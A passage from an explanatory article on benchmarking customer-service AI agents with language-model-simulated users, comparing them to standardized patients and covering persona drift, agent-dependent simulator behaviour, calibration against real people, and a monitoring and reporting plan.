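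The 138 forms from six years amount to about one for every 435 hours of support, which is too few to catch an SP whose portrayal slips on a single afternoon, even if many other checks went unrecorded. Uzelli Yılmaz and colleagues don't report how many SPs the program retrained or replaced, or whether retraining worked. They cite an international comparison in which programs in Australia, Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom all used informal methods to identify underperforming SPs. Most relied on feedback from tutors and learners, and only a few used a standard form.

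Some examiners have tried the reverse approach of sending in a candidate whose ability they already know. In *Performance of 'standardized examinees' in a standardized-patient examination of clinical skills*, Pangaro, Worth-Dickstein and colleagues (1997) tested whether medical residents could play students who perform at a specified level. The residents sat a prototype National Board of Medical Examiners examination that fourth-year students were taking. In *Use of "standardized examinees" to screen for standardized-patient scoring bias*, Worth-Dickstein, Pangaro and colleagues asked whether such examinees could also show a set level of confidence. If a standardized examinee performs as trained and still gets an unexpected score, the likely cause is the SP's acting or scoring. The same idea works for simulated users and is easier to apply, because an evaluator can freeze an agent completely.

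### What portrayal errors do to candidates' scores

Tamblyn found a significant inverse relationship between an SP's accuracy and the student's competence score. An SP who forgets a confusing symptom may make the diagnosis easier. SPs who learned the case carelessly may also have scored students generously. The correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that an inaccurate portrayal need not lower a student's score.

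Tamblyn also distinguished random errors from systematic ones. A random error, such as forgetting a symptom in some encounters, makes scores less precise. A systematic error, such as getting the symptom wrong every time, can bias a comparison if the students being compared met different SPs. In the Alberta examination, a systematic error by one SP would have affected every candidate in that SP's track and nobody in the others. Baig and colleagues reported 109 passes but didn't examine how the SPs affected the results.

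None of these studies counts how many pass/fail results would have changed with a different SP. As a rough illustration, suppose that differences in portrayal shift a candidate's score at each station with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently of the other stations. The average shift over ten stations would then have a standard deviation of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. A shift of that size would matter mainly to candidates close to the pass mark.

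A benchmark with one simulator has no such protection. The same model plays every customer, so if it is too polite in one task, it is probably too polite in most of them. Adding tasks makes the agent's score more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the score the agent would get with real customers.

### Personas that fade during a conversation

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models keep up a role. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with high or moderate symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), telling a friend about the school day. The study had 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, half from the student. After every four messages, four model raters independently scored those messages on an 18-item symptom scale that runs from 0 to 54.

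With no reminder of the role, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers tried repeating the whole role, giving a two-sentence reminder, and having another model write a correction about the symptoms that had changed. Some reminders were given on a fixed schedule and others only when the ratings had changed. The last column of the table shows how much each method slowed the decline after the second rating, when reminders could first take effect.

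| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Whole role, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Whole role, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The trigger for a reminder was

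|current rating − first rating| ≥ about 4.3 points

The threshold was the typical standard deviation of first ratings among conversations without reminders. Sending reminders only when ratings crossed this threshold had no overall advantage over the fixed schedule. Ratings crossed it so often that the median conversation received four repetitions of the role or five short reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. The effect of a reminder wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, ratings changed by less than one point over a stretch with a reminder and fell by about five over a stretch without one.

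The specific correction looks far better, but the test was biased toward it because the model that wrote the corrections saw ratings on the same 18 items used to measure success, as if a trainer had coached an SP on the exact checklist before an examination. The corrections also aimed to match the rating from the first four messages. If a simulated customer starts out overacting, this method will keep her doing so, so the target should come from people.

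Retail conversations on τ-bench run to about 16 messages, and a portrayal can begin to fade within that length. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) rated simulated students with ADHD on a scale from 0 to 36 over nine exchanges, or 18 messages. Between the first three exchanges and the last three, the average rating fell by 4.0 points for students with strong symptoms and 2.8 for those with moderate ones. When the models filled in a questionnaire about themselves at the same points, their answers hardly changed. Self-reports are therefore a poor way to check whether a simulated customer still seems upset.

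The decline shrank to only 0.1 points when fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework replaced the free conversation. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues caution that the models may have kept the role in the free version, and that the talk may have moved to subjects that gave the student fewer chances to show symptoms. An evaluator can allow for this by comparing a simulated customer's reactions to similar events, such as an early refusal and a late one, instead of comparing all early messages with all late ones.

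#### Strong traits repeat better than moderate ones

The same study had five models write 4,962 accounts of a school day or workday. In the school accounts, the observers' ratings had a standard deviation of 2.6 points for strong symptoms and 4.8 for moderate ones. Part of this spread came from differences between the models and between three wordings of the role, so these figures don't measure the variation within one model using one wording. Ratings for weak symptoms varied even more, mainly because of a few extreme accounts.

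A designer of user simulators who keeps only the roles that a model repeats consistently may end up with extreme users, since the extreme student came out much the same each time while the moderate one varied. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues stress that a stable persona may still misrepresent real students. They add that moderate ADHD varies in real life, so some inconsistency may be realistic.

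### A user who changes with the agent

A simulated user can also behave differently with different agents, even when its written role is the same. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun et al., 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may fill in details missing from the role by playing a serious athlete when the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and a less active man when the coach speaks more generally. If the simulated man prefers the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may have played a man who is easier to please.

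The average response to an agent can be written as

E[Y | A, L] = Σ E[Y | A, X, L] × P(X | A, L)

where Y is the user's response, A the agent, L the written role and X the complete person, including everything the role leaves out. The sum runs over all the people who fit the role. In a randomized trial with real people, the last term is P(X | L), because meeting a particular agent can't change who someone was beforehand. A language model has learned from text in which athletes are more likely to have technical coaches, so the agent's style changes its guess about the user.

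Lin and colleagues tested for this with negative controls, which are questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the agent. They measured the difference between the answers with

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(answer with agent 1) − P(answer with agent 2)|

The total variation distance (TVD) is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. In one experiment, simulated users of a given age and sex talked with an agent that was either positive or negative about a book or film. The researchers then asked the simulated users about their citizenship, race and politics, and whether they had heard of the title. In another experiment, the researchers put a leading statement before a political survey question. For most models, the researchers used 100 personas with 30 trials each.

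The answers to the control questions differed substantially in most settings, but those from two of the smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, differed little in conversations about films. Adding detail to the role didn't always reduce the difference. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased it for several models. Details about religion and the subject of the conversation usually reduced it, but they had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B in the conversations about books and films.

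An evaluator can ask similar questions of the customer returning a dress, such as whether she has bought from the shop before. The evaluator should ask each question in a separate copy of the finished conversation, so that it doesn't affect the score. If she says yes in 30% of conversations with one agent and 50% with another, the TVD is 0.2. Random variation alone produces a value above zero, so the evaluator should compare it with the TVD between two sets of conversations with the same agent. These questions must concern things settled before the chat began. If she is angrier with a rude agent, that is a reaction the test should measure.

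### Success with different simulators and different people

*Lost in Simulation* reports that an agent's score varied with the model simulating the user. Seshadri and colleagues first ran all 115 τ-bench retail tasks three times with each of four models as the customer and GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap of almost nine points between the two Claude models is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the error. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had seen the benchmark during training.

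The study then compared simulated customers with about 340 people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. The other participants were aged 18 to 34. Each person did four of 18 tasks, using instructions that omitted names and most directives, and was asked to behave naturally.

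The 18 tasks came from six levels of difficulty, three from each. A task's level was the number of times GPT-4o had solved it in five attempts with GPT-4o as the customer. For each group of people, the researchers calculated

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with people − success with simulator|

where i is the level of difficulty and wᵢ the share of the group's conversations at that level. In the table, the last column shows how the error changed after the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite.

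| Group | Agent's success (%) | Calibration error (points) | Change with less politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6 | 11.7 | +2.4 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4 | 20.3 | −4.9 |
| India | 46.2 | 18.9 | −6.2 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 | −4.2 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 | +1.0 |

With the simulated customer, the agent's overall success on these tasks was 50.0%, almost the same as with speakers of Standard American English. But success with the simulator was too low on some tasks and too high on others. Among all American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and in 39.0% on tasks it had solved three times out of five with the simulator.

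Some of this error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task that the agent solves 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row. If that happens, the task is placed in the lowest level by bad luck, and the agent will probably do better on it next time, whoever plays the customer. Even a perfect simulator would therefore have a calibration error above zero. This doesn't explain the differences between groups, since the tasks and the simulator's results were the same for all of them.

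The difference between the two American dialect groups was statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was 8 points among participants under 35 and 19 points among those 55 and over, although only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers were in the older group. The differences between countries weren't significant.

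Failures with people also had different causes from failures with simulated customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people mainly to the customer, who might have misunderstood the task or done only part of it, and 24.5% to the agent. With simulated customers, they attributed 40.0% to the customer and 48.9% to the agent. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would learn too little about helping a confused customer.

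#### The effect of one mild directive

The simulated customer used polite words in 39.2% of messages, about twice the human rate of 19.9%. Seshadri and colleagues therefore told it to use such words at most once or twice per conversation. When they reran the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different level of difficulty, and the agent's overall success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. Calibration improved for three of the five groups in the table and worsened for the other two. Among speakers of Standard American English, calibration error fell by 5.0 points for the youngest group and rose by 5.5 for the oldest.

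Chance could produce much the same change in benchmark results, even if the one harmless sentence had no effect. Five attempts at each of 18 tasks make 90 conversations, and the number of successes fell from 45 to 42. Levels are also unstable. If each task's true success rate were exactly what the first five attempts showed, we would expect seven or eight tasks to change level in a second set of attempts with the same prompt. If the true rates are instead 90% for the easiest tasks and 10% for the hardest, the expected number rises to about ten.

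The comparison has no second set of runs with the original prompt, which would have shown how many tasks change level even when the prompt stays the same. The opposite effects on different groups are also uncertain, because they depend on the same reshuffled levels. Still, there is no reason to expect one level of politeness to suit everyone. When the researchers instead gave the simulated customer a typical name and a city from each country, calibration improved by 7.9 points for India, worsened by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. An evaluator who adjusts a directive until the simulator matches one group should check the other groups before using it.

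### Ordinary users and stress tests

Whether a strong portrayal is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to know. SP trainers already judge performances this way. The reports that Uzelli Yılmaz and colleagues collected include two adjustments that would be faults in an examination. An instructor noted that one SP's anger "seemed to be scaled to the learner's ability". A trainer accepted that another SP had given out information generously, because the student was a beginner and it kept the interview moving.

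If a benchmark is meant to estimate how an agent will do with a shop's customers, exaggerated behavior is an error, and so is including too many angry customers. A stress test instead measures how the agent handles a customer who is unusually angry, confused or impatient. Methods such as TraitBasis, which amplify a trait inside the model, are useful for stress tests if the results are labeled as stress-test results.

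Suppose a shop's agent succeeds with 70% of ordinary customers and 40% of furious ones, and 2% of the shop's customers are furious. Its expected success rate is 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 40%, or 69.4%. A benchmark in which half the customers are furious would give 55%. The separate rates for ordinary and furious customers are useful, but the 55% isn't the success rate for any actual group of customers.

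Even in a stress test, the simulated customer should be someone who could exist. A customer who types sobs between asterisks tests how an agent handles input it will hardly ever receive, and one who forgets what she wanted tests nothing about the agent. Passing a stress test also doesn't show that an agent can cope with ordinary people. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, real people were harder for the agent than most simulators were, even though they weren't especially dramatic.

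### A monitoring plan

The plan below is for a benchmark meant to represent ordinary customers. Its sample sizes and intervals are starting points, and no study has tested them together.

| What to check | Sample | When | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and goal | All conversations by program, 50 by a reader | Throughout | The customer gets a fact or the goal wrong in more than 5% |
| Two-sided portrayal checklist | 50 random conversations per agent | At the start, then every 500 conversations | Seven or more are out of range on an item where 5% of people are |
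| Fading | The same 50 | At the same times | Reactions to similar events weaken more than people's do |
| Fixed reference agent | 20 tasks, five times each | Before each evaluation, weekly during it, and after any change | Behavior or success falls outside the range of earlier runs |
| Control questions | 100 conversations per agent | Once for each new agent | Answers differ more between agents than between two runs of one agent |
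| Human reference | 40 new people, or recent chat records | Yearly, or when the service changes | People no longer fit the old ranges |

The threshold of seven or more out-of-range conversations in 50 is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases. If the simulator's true rate is still 5%, the check will give a false alarm about 1% of the time. It will detect a rise to 20% about 90% of the time, but a rise to 10% only about a quarter of the time. Checking all seven items on the checklist makes false alarms more common, so the first alarm should lead to another 50 conversations and the second to a stop.

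The reference agent serves as the standardized examinee. Its model, prompt and tools never change, so if its results change, the simulator or something else in the test has changed. This is hard to do with models that companies offer only online, because the company may update or withdraw them. Seshadri and colleagues had considered Claude Sonnet 3.5 for their study, but it was no longer available after October 2025. A scripted agent that gives the same replies every time is a cruder substitute, but no company can withdraw it. An evaluator who has to replace the simulator should first run the old and new versions with the same agents.

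After a stop, the evaluator sets aside all scores since the last successful check, corrects the simulator, rehearses it on separate tasks and reruns the affected conversations. Rerunning conversations is easier with a simulator than with an SP, because an OSCE director can rarely recall candidates to repeat a station. Deleting only the conversations with a faulty portrayal could raise a bad agent's score, because a bad agent may provoke more extreme reactions and its worst conversations would then be removed. If the evaluator does exclude any conversations, readers need to know how many came from each agent and what the scores were with them included.

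The published score should come with enough information for readers to judge the simulated customer as well as the agent. The example entries are invented.

| To report | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Ordinary customers; stress-test results appear separately |
| Simulator | Model name, version, settings and dates, with the full prompt |
| Agent's success | 68% with simulator A, 74% with simulator B |
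| Success with people | 63% on 40 of the same tasks, with 120 participants |
| Groups of people | 66% for native speakers of English, 57% for others |
| Portrayal | Polite words in 24% of messages, against 18% for people; distress within the human range |
| Drift | Complaints after a refusal fell by a third late in the chat; people's did not |
| Stops and exclusions | One stop, 400 conversations repeated, none excluded |
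| Stress test | 41% with very angry customers, who make up about 2% of the shop's chats |
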